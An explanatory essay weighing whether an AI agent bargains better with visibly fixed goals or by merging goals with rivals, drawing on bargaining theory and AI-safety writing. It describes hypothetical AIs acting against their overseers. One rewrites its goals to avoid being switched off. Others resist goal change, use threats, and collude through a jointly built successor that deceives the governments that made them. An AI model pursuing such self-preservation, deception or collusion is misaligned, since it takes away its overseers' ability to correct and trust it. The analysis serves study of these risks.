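# Fixed Goals or Merged Goals: Which Serves an Agent Better in Bargaining and Cooperation

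## Goals, bargaining and what it means to merge

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide a gain that none of them can have without the others' agreement. In one of its simplest problems, two agents must split $100, and if they cannot agree, both get nothing. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about what it wants, such as a person, a trade union, a company or an AI system.

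Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, note that most economic theory treats an agent's goals as externally given and unchangeable. This is a fair assumption for people, who can't rewrite their motives at will or open them for inspection, but software might be able to do both. An advanced AI agent could then face a choice before bargaining starts. It could make its goals visibly impossible to change, so that others have to work around them and perhaps give way, or it could merge its goals with the other side's, so that the two stop working against each other and achieve more.

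### Splitting $100

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) defines a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. The difficulty is agreeing on which way. If two agents have $100 to divide, an even split and an $80–$20 split both leave each of them better off than no deal, but they disagree about which to choose. According to Muthoo (2000), a primer for non-specialists, negotiations of this kind often determine wages and the prices of oil, gas and computer chips.

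Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how much the agent wants it. The strength of these preferences matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to getting nothing, 70 to $50 and 100 to $100. It will choose a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because the toss has an average utility of only 50. In the plain version of the $100 problem, each agent's utility is the number of dollars it gets.

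Real agents may not rank their options consistently, but those that don't are worse off for it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis (Omohundro, 2009). That person drives in circles, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. Other agents can exploit such a loop, and Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove it.

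The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they reach no deal, which is $0 apiece in the example. Neither side will accept less than this. If one agent could get $30 elsewhere, it would turn down any offer below $30, and the two would be bargaining over the remaining $70.

An outcome is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. Every split that uses up the whole $100 is efficient, even $99 to $1, so an efficient outcome can be unfair. Walking away with nothing is inefficient, but bargainers do walk away. *Bargaining* (2024), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists strikes, lawsuits and wars among the costly failures that bargaining models have to explain. It also raises the question of how much of the total is wasted when each side tries to get a bigger share.

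The last basic concept, commitment, is a binding, visible restriction on one's own future choices. If one agent could sign an unbreakable contract never to accept less than $80 and show it to the other, the second agent would have to choose between $20 and nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling made the tactic famous in 1960, with examples such as union officials who stir up their members around wage talks. Most real commitments are weaker than that contract. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) treats them as partial, meaning that a bargainer can back out but loses something by doing so.

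### Why an agent normally protects its goal

A change of goal would be an unusually strong commitment, since nobody has to force an agent to pursue what it already wants. But an agent has good reason not to change its goal, because it must judge the change by the goal it holds now. Miller and colleagues use the stock example of an AI whose one final goal (the thing it values for its own sake) is to make paperclips. If this AI considers switching to thumbtacks, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will probably keep the old one. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess-playing robot that resists being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

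Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model an agent can, at every step, act on the world and also pick the utility function it will have at the next step. It scores each option by an expected sum:

u(1) + γ·u(2) + γ²·u(3) + …

Here u(1), u(2) and so on are the utilities of what happens at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The agent predicts that its future self will act on whatever goal it then has, but it scores the results by the goal it has today. Everitt and colleagues prove that, as a result, the agent may change itself, but only in ways that don't make its later choices worse by its original goal.

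The result depends heavily on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. If a bug in its chess program lets this agent reset its own utility function, it will set the function to return the maximum whatever happens on the board. So goal preservation follows from looking ahead and judging outcomes by one's present goal, not from intelligence alone.

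Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time the old goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it. A critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the wish to finish. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she is giving it up. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters little for bargaining. In the online discussion of the paper, Southan granted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent likelier to achieve it, and denied only that dropping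 one is irrational. Gallow, who is sceptical about parts of the wider theory of what AIs would want, also finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping them. That tendency is enough to mean that an agent needs a special reason to change its goals.

### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro gave such a reason along with the original argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume the following year, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, with a few exceptions. The 2008 talk describes three cases. In one, the utility function refers to itself, so the agent gets what it wants by editing the function. In another, the utility function takes up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Omohundro thought neither was likely to matter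 much.

The remaining case, which Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, concerns conflict. An agent changes its utility function so that it prefers to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and then reveals the new function to a possible attacker. If the attacker believes the agent would now retaliate, it may decide not to attack, which leaves the agent better off than it was before the change.

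Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best plan under its old goal can include changing that goal. This answers the objection that if a plan made under a new goal served the old goal better, the agent could have chosen that plan without changing its goal. In their example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions threatens to destroy everything the victim cares about unless the victim comes to care about something else. Pretending to have changed would not help, because the villain is checking the victim's goal, not their behaviour.

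The $100 split gives the same answer in numbers. Take an agent whose utility is its dollars, and suppose it expects an even split. Miller and colleagues have it adopt an "eighty percent" utility function, which makes it hugely unhappy with anything under $80. One way to write that is:

- a deal that gives it $80 or more is worth the number of dollars;
- a deal that gives it less than $80 is worth the number of dollars minus 1,000;
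- no deal is worth 0.

The agent now rates an offer of $79 at −921, so it prefers no deal and will refuse. If the other agent can see this and cares only about money, it takes the $20. The first agent then gets $80 instead of the $50 it expected, which is better by its original goal. Announcing a demand for $80 while keeping the old goal would not have worked, because the other agent knows that an agent that only wants dollars will accept a final offer of $50.

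To make the agent a tough bargainer, the penalty has to apply to accepting a bad deal, not to every outcome that leaves it with less than $80. Miller and colleagues' wording blurs this distinction. If the penalty of 1,000 also applied when there was no deal, the agent would rate $50 at −950 and walking away at −1,000, so it would take the $50.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its goal. The first, which they think is likely to be both necessary and sufficient, is that the agent expects the change to serve its old goal better. This will usually be true only if the other two conditions hold: the agent cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would leave its goal alone, because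 it would not care how others treated it.

An agent can gain by changing its goals even if the other agent might not notice, as long as noticing is likely enough. Suppose the other agent notices the change with probability p, in which case the changed agent gets $80. Otherwise the other agent holds out for an even split, which the changed agent refuses, and it gets nothing. Changing then earns 80p dollars on average, against $50 for staying the same, so it pays only if p is above 62.5 per cent. Below that, the agent loses more on average by refusing even splits than it gains from the larger share.

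These conditions also show why the theorem and the exception do not contradict each other. Everitt and colleagues assume that changes the agent makes inside itself cannot affect what the environment does next. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and it is harmless for a robot alone with a chessboard. It fails when another party can read the agent's goal and respond to it.

The exception applies to promises as well as threats. Miller and colleagues open with a story about a paperclip-making AI whose programmers fear it and could switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but sees that its future self would break the promise once it had nothing to fear, and that the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It can't make paperclips if it is switched off,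 so the change serves its original goal, just as acquiring a taste for revenge served the earlier agent's.

Researchers disagree about how often a system would want to change its utility function. Omohundro's 2013 paper calls such situations "rare and artificial", while Miller and colleagues believe there are a vast number of them. Neither offers a count, and both argue from imagined cases. Which view seems right depends on whether one pictures a lone machine guarding its goal against tampering or many agents that can see one another's inner workings and harm one another.

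### Demands, trades and mergers

An agent can have a fixed goal, one it will not or cannot change, without having a fixed demand, a minimum share below which it refuses any deal. Suppose a paperclip maker that can never want anything but paperclips gets a final offer of $20 out of the $100. It accepts, because it can buy more paperclips with $20 than with nothing. The "eighty percent" agent does have a fixed demand, but it got that demand by changing its goal. Anyone who claims that fixed goals win better terms therefore has to explain why an agent that won't change its goal would also hold out for a larger share.

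Trade and merger are just as easy to confuse. Suppose the paperclip maker splits the $100 evenly with an agent that cares only about thumbtacks. If each spends its $50 on its own product, they have traded. Each still places no value on what the other makes and would take the other's $50 if it could get away with it. In a merger, agents replace themselves with, or turn themselves into, an agent that pursues a combination of their goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that create binding trust by both rewriting their utility functions to give half the weight to each product. After that they agree on how to spend the whole $100, and neither has a reason to rob the other. Some writers on AI imagine powerful systems making such a deal, which they call a value handshake, instead of going to war.

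An agent that can show others what it wants may get more by keeping its goal fixed or by adopting some of their goals as its own. Both strategies require others to see the agent's goal and believe that it will last, so transparency alone does not favour either one. The remaining question is when each strategy works better.

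## The case for goals that visibly cannot change

The case for fixed goals grew out of an older argument about giving up choices, which Schelling made in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay leaves aside the search for deals that are better for everyone and looks at the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Wherever the two sides settle, at least one would have taken less rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. So the situation itself doesn't determine where the bargaining stops.

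### Losing the power to concede

Schelling's answer was that a bargainer can settle the matter by giving up the ability to retreat. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer could make this true by moving the business that makes the location convenient, but would then gain nothing by buying the house at $16,000. Schelling instead has the buyer make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would now pay $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, and so would walk away. At $16,000, the buyer still gets a house worth $20,000. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

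The bet penalises paying too much without making the house any less valuable. The "eighty percent" agent's penalty for accepting a bad deal works the same way.

Schelling saw several weaknesses in the tactic. The seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so such a contract often just moves the negotiation to someone else. A rewritten goal has no third party to pay off, which is one reason to think it would be more binding. A commitment is also useless if the other side doesn't see or understand it, and the buyer can commit to a price the seller won't accept. If another buyer has offered $17,000, for example, the bet just loses the first buyer the house.

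The evidence for the theory came mostly from observation. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling describes having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. In the 1956 essay, he admits that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

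Schelling remarks in the essay that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. For example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

### Anger as a commitment

In *Passions within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank (1988) applies this idea to emotions. He imagines that Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no use for a local reputation for toughness. If Jones cares only about money, a threat to prosecute is empty and Smith can safely take the briefcase. But suppose Jones would be angry enough to give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see the thief punished. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase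 alone, and Jones never has to go to court.

In bargaining, too, someone known to dislike unfair deals can credibly walk away from one, even when accepting it would pay. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) develops a model in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them commit to actions that will later look unattractive. An AI that can rewrite its utility function might be able to choose its tastes for this purpose, which people can't do at will.

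Emotions don't bind people absolutely. A wronged person can let the matter drop but stay resentful, just as a hungry person can refuse to eat but stay hungry. Frank compares the lingering feeling to a tax on acting against it. A large enough payment could outweigh the tax, so anger is a partial commitment of the kind Muthoo studied. An AI could in principle strengthen its commitment by setting its own tax as high as it liked.

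Experiments give the theory some support. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) uses the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. In the standard game, rejection leaves both with nothing, and 60–70 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers. When rejection cost only the responder money, 30–40 per cent still rejected. The rate was similar when rejecting also couldn't show the proposer that the responder was angry, so the people who rejected in that version can't have been trying to influence the proposer. This is what one would expect if anger is a commitment, which has to hold even when acting on it does no good. But roughly half as many people rejected when doing so no longer hurt the proposer, so many do seem to respond to what a rejection achieves.

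The experiment also doesn't show that getting angry helps a bargainer. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Social Functional Approach to Emotions in Bargaining*, found that bargainers who showed anger could end up with less when the opponent had a chance to deceive them, or when little depended on whether they rejected the opponent's offer. The second finding fits Schelling's theory, since a threat to refuse has no force if refusing does little harm. The first fits less well, because it suggests that an opponent may respond to anger by cheating instead of conceding. Frank's theory also requires that others can tell real anger from an act, and Collins (2012), in an admiring review titled *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are so hard to fake.

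### Promises and threats to Alice

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI that can rewrite its own goal. In their example, Alice can be nice or mean to the AI, which then decides how to respond. The AI would like to promise her a reward for being nice. To illustrate, suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward reduces that by 3. If she is nice and the AI rewards her, it ends up with 7 instead of the 0 it would get if she were mean. But once she has been nice, it could withhold the reward and keep all 10. Alice can foresee this, so she is mean and the AI gets 0.

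Threatening her works no better. If punishing her would lower the AI's payoff from 0 to −2, then once she has been mean, the AI does better by doing nothing, so she has no reason to worry about the threat.

Now suppose that the AI rewrites its utility function so that breaking its word lowers its utility by 5, and lets Alice see the change. Withholding a promised reward would leave it with 5, so it prefers to give the reward and have 7. Failing to carry out a threat would leave it with −5, so it prefers to punish her and have −2. In either case Alice now does better by being nice. By its original goal, the AI gets 7 if it uses the promise and 10 if it uses the threat. The threat leaves it with more because, as Schelling also pointed out, a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, while a promise that works still has to be kept.

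Miller and colleagues add that others will distrust an AI that doesn't make itself honest in this way once they know it could. They compare this to a spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date or in a business negotiation. If everyone knew you could cast it, not casting it would look suspicious.

The "eighty percent" agent uses the same method to get a larger share, but it has to choose its demand before it knows everything about the other side. If the other agent can get $30 elsewhere, it will turn down $20, and the "eighty percent" agent will get nothing, when a more flexible agent might have got as much as $70. Two "eighty percent" agents would also get nothing from each other. Miller and colleagues conclude that it is very uncertain how an AI would change its utility function to negotiate better, because it could face so many kinds of negotiation.

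### Refusing blackmail

An agent could also change its goals to protect itself from blackmail. Miller and colleagues describe a blackmailer who threatens to harm a victim unless the victim hands over resources. The threat works best if the victim believes that refusing will bring the harm and paying will prevent it. An agent that has publicly rewritten its utility function to make giving in extremely unpleasant will refuse even when it believes the threat, so a blackmailer who knows this has nothing to gain by threatening it.

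Fixed goals have to be visible early. Schelling warns that a potential victim should show obstinacy before the other side commits itself to a threat, because after that, obstinacy only ensures that both sides lose. Some trucks, for example, carried signs stating that the driver had no control over the alarm and locks. A robber who read the sign knew that threatening the driver was pointless.

An agent that cares about very unlikely outcomes might need this protection even against strangers who make implausible threats. Suppose someone tells a paperclip maximiser that they will destroy a million billion paperclips unless it pays them. Even if it thinks there is only a one in a trillion chance that this is true, the expected loss is 1,000 paperclips, so it will pay anything less than that. This is known as Pascal's mugging. Miller and colleagues suggest several changes that would help, such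 as making the agent want revenge on anyone who tries it.

The difficulty is defining blackmail. Miller and colleagues say that refusing to settle for less than $80 seems close to it. But they ask how that differs from reasonably asking for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that hated giving in to every such demand couldn't buy coffee. It also couldn't bribe some of its enemies to join its side, which might be sensible.

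Schelling's essay suggests a partial test for blackmail. Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as fight back when attacked. Others are threats to do something the threatener would have no reason to do, before or after the event, except that it had made the threat. The barista's threat is of the first kind, because the café is better off keeping the latte than giving it away. But Schelling's examples of the second kind include threatening to call a costly strike over a few cents, so the test would treat some ordinary wage bargaining as blackmail.

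The test is also less reliable when agents can change their goals. An agent that wants only dollars has no reason to turn down a final offer of $50, so its threat to do so fails the test. If it rewrites itself to hate anything below $80, it prefers no deal to $50 and the same threat passes, even though the other agent is no better off. An agent that refuses too many kinds of demand will lose ordinary deals, but if it refuses too few, it can still be extorted by demands that look like hard bargaining.

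### When the other side is only unsure

An agent may not need to change its goal if others can't see what it is. In 1991 the game theorist Roger Myerson analysed two bargainers who take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. There is a small chance that one of them is obstinate, which means it always demands a particular share and never accepts less. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) summarise his result in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of later work. If both sides are patient, the one that might be obstinate can't end up with much less than that share, whichever side is more patient.

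To see why, suppose the first agent demands $80 out of $100 and the second thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the first is obstinate. The second agent can take the other $20 at any time, so it will wait only if the first might soon back down. Say it needs at least a 10 per cent chance of that in each round. Each time the first agent insists, the second has to raise its estimate that the first is obstinate, to 1.1 per cent after one round and 1.2 per cent after two. After 43 rounds the estimate is about 93 per cent. The chance that the first agent will back down is then at most about 7 per cent, which is less than the second needs, so it gives in.

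The wait shrinks to almost nothing as offers become more frequent. As the last possible moment for giving in approaches, the first agent can get nearly $80 just by insisting a little longer, so it won't settle for much less. The second agent can then gain very little by waiting, and will wait only if it thinks the first is very likely to back down almost at once. Each time the first agent doesn't back down, the second loses much of its remaining hope that the first is flexible.

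A flexible agent can therefore profit by imitating an obstinate one. But if the other side can read its utility function and see that it only wants dollars, the bluff fails, and the agent would need a real fixed demand instead. Myerson's result also applies only when one side might be obstinate and the other is known not to be.

### A fixed goal without a fixed demand

None of the agents that improved their terms did so just by keeping an unchangeable goal. The house buyer placed a bet, and the AI that dealt with Alice added a penalty to its utility function. Myerson's flexible bargainer gained by seeming to have a demand it didn't have.

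An agent that can prove it will always want as many dollars as possible still accepts a final offer of $1, just as the paperclip maker accepted $20. Proving that its goal is fixed may even leave it worse off, because the other agent can then offer $1 without worrying that the first agent has rewritten itself to hate small offers.

It won't always do this badly, since the other agent may not be able to make a truly final offer. In the standard model, two agents that want only dollars take turns making offers, and each loses by delay. If one loses 10 per cent a year and the other 5 per cent, and offers come quickly, the first gets about a third of the money and the second about two thirds. The second does better because it is more patient, and neither gains from having a goal that can't change.

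The bargaining strength that Schelling described comes from a fixed demand. An agent can sometimes fix its demand without changing its goal, as the house buyer did. Some goals also include a fixed demand from the start. If an agent wants the $100 only to buy a machine that costs $80, and has no use for smaller sums, it loses nothing by refusing $50. The same is true of someone who has always hated unfair deals more than losing money. For agents like these, a visibly fixed goal brings better terms.

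But some agents value every dollar, can't make binding contracts, and deal with others who can read their goals. Such an agent can commit to a fixed demand only by changing its goal, so a goal that can't change leaves it in a weak position. For bargaining over shares, it would do best with a goal it can change only once.

### What a fixed goal does buy

One advantage of a fixed goal is that promises built into it will last. Alice has little reason to trust an AI that hates breaking its word if it can remove that feeling after she has been nice. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maker has changed its goal to include thumbtacks. A thumbtack maker won't necessarily trust it if the next change could easily remove them. A fixed goal solves this problem, but only for what the goal already contains. An AI that will always care only about paperclips still has no direct reason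 to reward Alice.

A goal that visibly cannot change may also help an agent indirectly, by making its reputation more valuable. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that publicly cheats one partner could then rewrite its utility function so that future partners will trust it. Because such an AI loses less by ruining its reputation, others will rely less on that reputation. An AI that can't repair the damage this way has more to lose by cheating. If it expects to need many partners in future, even one that only wants to make paperclips can make promises that others have some reason to believe.

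A fixed goal also protects an agent from pressure to change its goal. The villain with the scanner could gain something only because the victim could change. In a more worrying example from Miller and colleagues, the paperclip and thumbtack makers now share a goal that values both products equally, and they meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences.

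Suppose a war would leave the world with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave it with 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, war is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150, so they give in. The former paperclip maker now hates paperclips, although it agreed to both changes and each looked like an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that when it made the first change, it should also have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal.

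Fixing the shared goal would have given less protection than this. The hostile AI could have demanded that the other two stop making paperclips, without asking them to stop wanting any. With the same numbers, they would still have agreed, since 150 is more than 100. But they would have gone on valuing paperclips and could have started making them again once the threat had passed. If the paperclip maker had kept its original goal, it would have preferred war, which leaves 100 paperclips, to a surrender that leaves none.

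An agent that can't change its goal can't change it even to survive. If the paperclip maker's goal had been fixed, it could not have won over its frightened programmers by coming to care about what they wanted.

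## The case for merging goals

A paperclip maker that can change its goal can merge with a rival, as well as win over nervous programmers. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do.

### From companies to AIs

Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, which arise when people who act for others have interests of their own. For example, a manager in the merged company might build up a department the owners don't need.

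Two AIs could escape this problem by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing it all their information and assets. They would need to check, while building it, that it had the agreed utility function, but nobody would have to supervise it afterwards because it would have no private interests. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

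Dai also described a version without a third AI, in which each agent rewrites itself to maximise the same combined function. This should work just as well if someone they trust can check that they have all done it.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known version of the idea in his 2018 post *The Hour I First Believed*. He published it on April Fool's Day, but Issawiki's commentary of the same title treats it as serious and accepts its description of value handshakes as basically accurate. In the passage that LessWrong quotes in its entry on the subject, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs encounter each other midway.

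An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks could fight, but either might be wiped out, and both would have to spend resources on weapons. The winner might be too weak afterwards to resist another attacker, and the loser might destroy everything rather than surrender. The two AIs might also be able to predict the result, which would make the war pointless. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, they can replace themselves with a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

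Most of these are arguments for peace, and an ordinary treaty that gave each side half the universe would also avoid a war. Alexander claims that a merger has further advantages, because the new AI could put every resource to its best use without trading and would present a united front to third parties. Dai's message adds that nobody would have to keep enforcing the deal.

### What a merger adds to trade

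Suppose there are 100 units each of two resources. A unit of the first makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a unit of the second makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If a treaty splits both resources equally, the paperclip AI makes 100 paperclips from its half of the first and 50 from its half of the second, for a total of 150. The thumbtack AI likewise makes 150 thumbtacks. A merged AI that values the two products equally would use all of the first resource for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, and would make 200 of each.

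War would leave both AIs worse off than the merger, even by their original goals. If the fighting destroyed a third of the resources, the winner could make only 200 of its own product instead of 300. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the paperclip AI would then get 120 paperclips on average, and the thumbtack AI would get 80 thumbtacks.

But free and reliable trade would do equally well. After the treaty, the paperclip AI could swap its 50 units of the second resource for the thumbtack AI's 50 units of the first, and each would make 200 of what it wants without changing its goal. Since trade could also produce the extra 50, the merger's own advantage is whatever the two would have lost to bargaining, enforcement and hidden information in arranging the trade.

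Those losses could be large. Instead of an even swap, the paperclip AI could demand all 50 units of the first resource for only 25 of the second. It would then make 225 paperclips, while the thumbtack AI would make 150 thumbtacks, the same as with no trade. Each side therefore has a reason to hold out for a better rate, and they may have to bargain again whenever they find something new to exchange. A merger also requires them to bargain, over how much weight each goal gets, but only once.

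One of the AIs also has to deliver first. If the paperclip AI sends its 50 units and gets nothing back, it can make only 100 paperclips, while the thumbtack AI can make 250 thumbtacks. To prevent this, they might need guards, inspections or deposits.

Hidden information can stop a trade that both AIs would otherwise want. Suppose some units of the first resource are worn out and useless, and only their current owner can tell which. The paperclip AI forgoes one paperclip for each unit of the second resource it hands over. If it thinks more than half the units it would get in return are worn out, it expects less than one paperclip from each and refuses to swap. The thumbtack AI may have plenty of good units but no way to prove it. Once the two have merged their goals, neither gains by passing off a bad unit as a good one.

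The benefit of merging depends on how long the two sides will deal with each other. Suppose their resources renew every year, trading uses up 10 of each side's 200 products a year, and building a merged AI uses up 60 once. After six years the totals are equal, and from then on merging uses less. For a single exchange, merging would use up more than it saved.

Trade also has an advantage that Dai's message doesn't discuss: agents can do it in small steps. Two AIs that distrust each other can swap one unit at a time, so a cheat gets away with only one unit. In a merger of Dai's kind, they hand over everything they own, and they lose it all if the new AI turns out to want something else. Suppose the merger works as intended with probability p and is otherwise worthless to both. It is then worth 200p products to each side, so it beats the plain treaty only if p is above 75 per cent, and beats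 trade that uses up 10 products only if p is above 95 per cent. To beat a war that would leave the paperclip AI with 120 paperclips on average, p needs to be above only 60 per cent. Merging therefore looks best when the alternative is fighting, and much less attractive when trade already works fairly well.

### A united front

A third party can more easily divide two AIs that have only signed a treaty than two that have merged their goals. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI are trading and making 200 of each product when a third AI arrives. It offers the thumbtack AI enough extra material to make 250 thumbtacks if it stands aside while the newcomer seizes everything the paperclip AI has. The thumbtack AI places no value on paperclips, so it agrees. A merged AI would refuse because it would weigh the loss of 200 paperclips against the gain of 50 thumbtacks.

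Merging goals protects the partners from being played off against each other, but it doesn't make them hard to threaten. In Miller and colleagues' story, the two makers already shared a goal, and that is why they gave in to the AI that hated paperclips.

### When the partners disagree about the facts

Two months after the first message, Dai noticed that some AIs would turn down the merger proposed in it. In an example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ.

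If the AIs stay separate, each expects to get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so both try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 from an attempt and would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

Each AI has to judge the merger by its own beliefs, and by those beliefs it loses, even though an outsider might side with the merged AI because at most one of the two guesses can be right and at least one is badly overconfident. Trade doesn't have this problem, because traders can go on disagreeing about the facts. Dai concluded that AIs might agree to merge only into something irrational under standard decision theory. That makes the merger harder to specify, but the reasons for wanting one remain.

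### AIs without a utility function

All of this assumes that each AI has a utility function that it can isolate, show to the other AI and average with the other's. The paperclip maker has one because its inventors gave it one. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted gradually in training. No part of the program specifies goals for the system. It may act as if it had goals, but they may be so mixed up with everything else it has learned that nobody can separate them.

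Researchers disagree about how close current systems come to having a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The larger the model, the better a single utility function fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes produced a loop of preferences like that of Omohundro's traveller.

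Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put this to a harder test. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and produced three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They had models choose between these versions and 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version of a statement less often than a worse one. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6 per cent of the comparisons, up from 41.3 per cent without reasoning. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 74.3 per cent, so coherence didn't simply rise with size.

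The test is so strict that a model fails if it chooses one version 50 per cent of the time and the next better one 48 per cent, so these scores don't mean that its preferences are close to random. Both studies measured models' stated preferences, which may differ from what they pursue when they act. Still, the later results weaken the case for a merger that depends on averaging utility functions. A function that fits one set of a model's choices may fail on slightly different ones, so the model's partner would be agreeing to a utility function that neither of them could state accurately.

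Engineers can already merge neural networks by combining the numbers inside them, but this mixes everything the networks have learned, not just their goals. It also works poorly on networks that were trained separately. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that combining models that each specialise in one objective often produces sharp trade-offs between those objectives, because separate training makes the models incompatible. Its remedy is to train every model on a mixture of objectives, with extra weight on one. Rival AIs from different companies or countries would not have been trained this way.

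### Building a successor instead

Dai has several answers to this objection. AIs that improve themselves may end up with explicit utility functions anyway, because an explicit goal is easier to protect from drift and manipulation. Two AIs might also find the parts of their networks that encode their values and build something that optimises for both sets of values. Dai's most general reply is that AIs don't need utility functions to merge their goals. They could negotiate and then jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. Humans do something loosely similar when they raise children together, though Dai expects the process to be much easier and more effective for AIs.

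A successor of this kind appears in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. The leading American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace them both with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both nations, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, which differ from what their makers intended. An appendix explains that nobody can build such a system today, but that it should be easy once someone can make a superintelligent AI reliably follow a specification. Such an AI could follow a treaty as well as a company's specification.

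Under this reply, the partners no longer need to extract their own utility functions, but they do need to be able to give a new AI the values they choose and be confident that it has them. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that they could do this in time. Gatlen guesses there is a 90 per cent chance that the American AI would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them with more than 99 per cent accuracy. This estimate is intuitive, and it would matter less if the AIs could settle for a rougher compromise. But the concern is reasonable, since an AI that worries about losing its values has as much reason to fear a badly made successor as a hostile rival.

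Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a war had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the American AI in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 per cent chance that the American AI survives and a 20 per cent chance that the Chinese one survives. This doubles each AI's chance of winning, and neither has to merge its values with the other's. However, the loser gets nothing, and Gatlen admits it is unclear who would make sure the loser was deleted.

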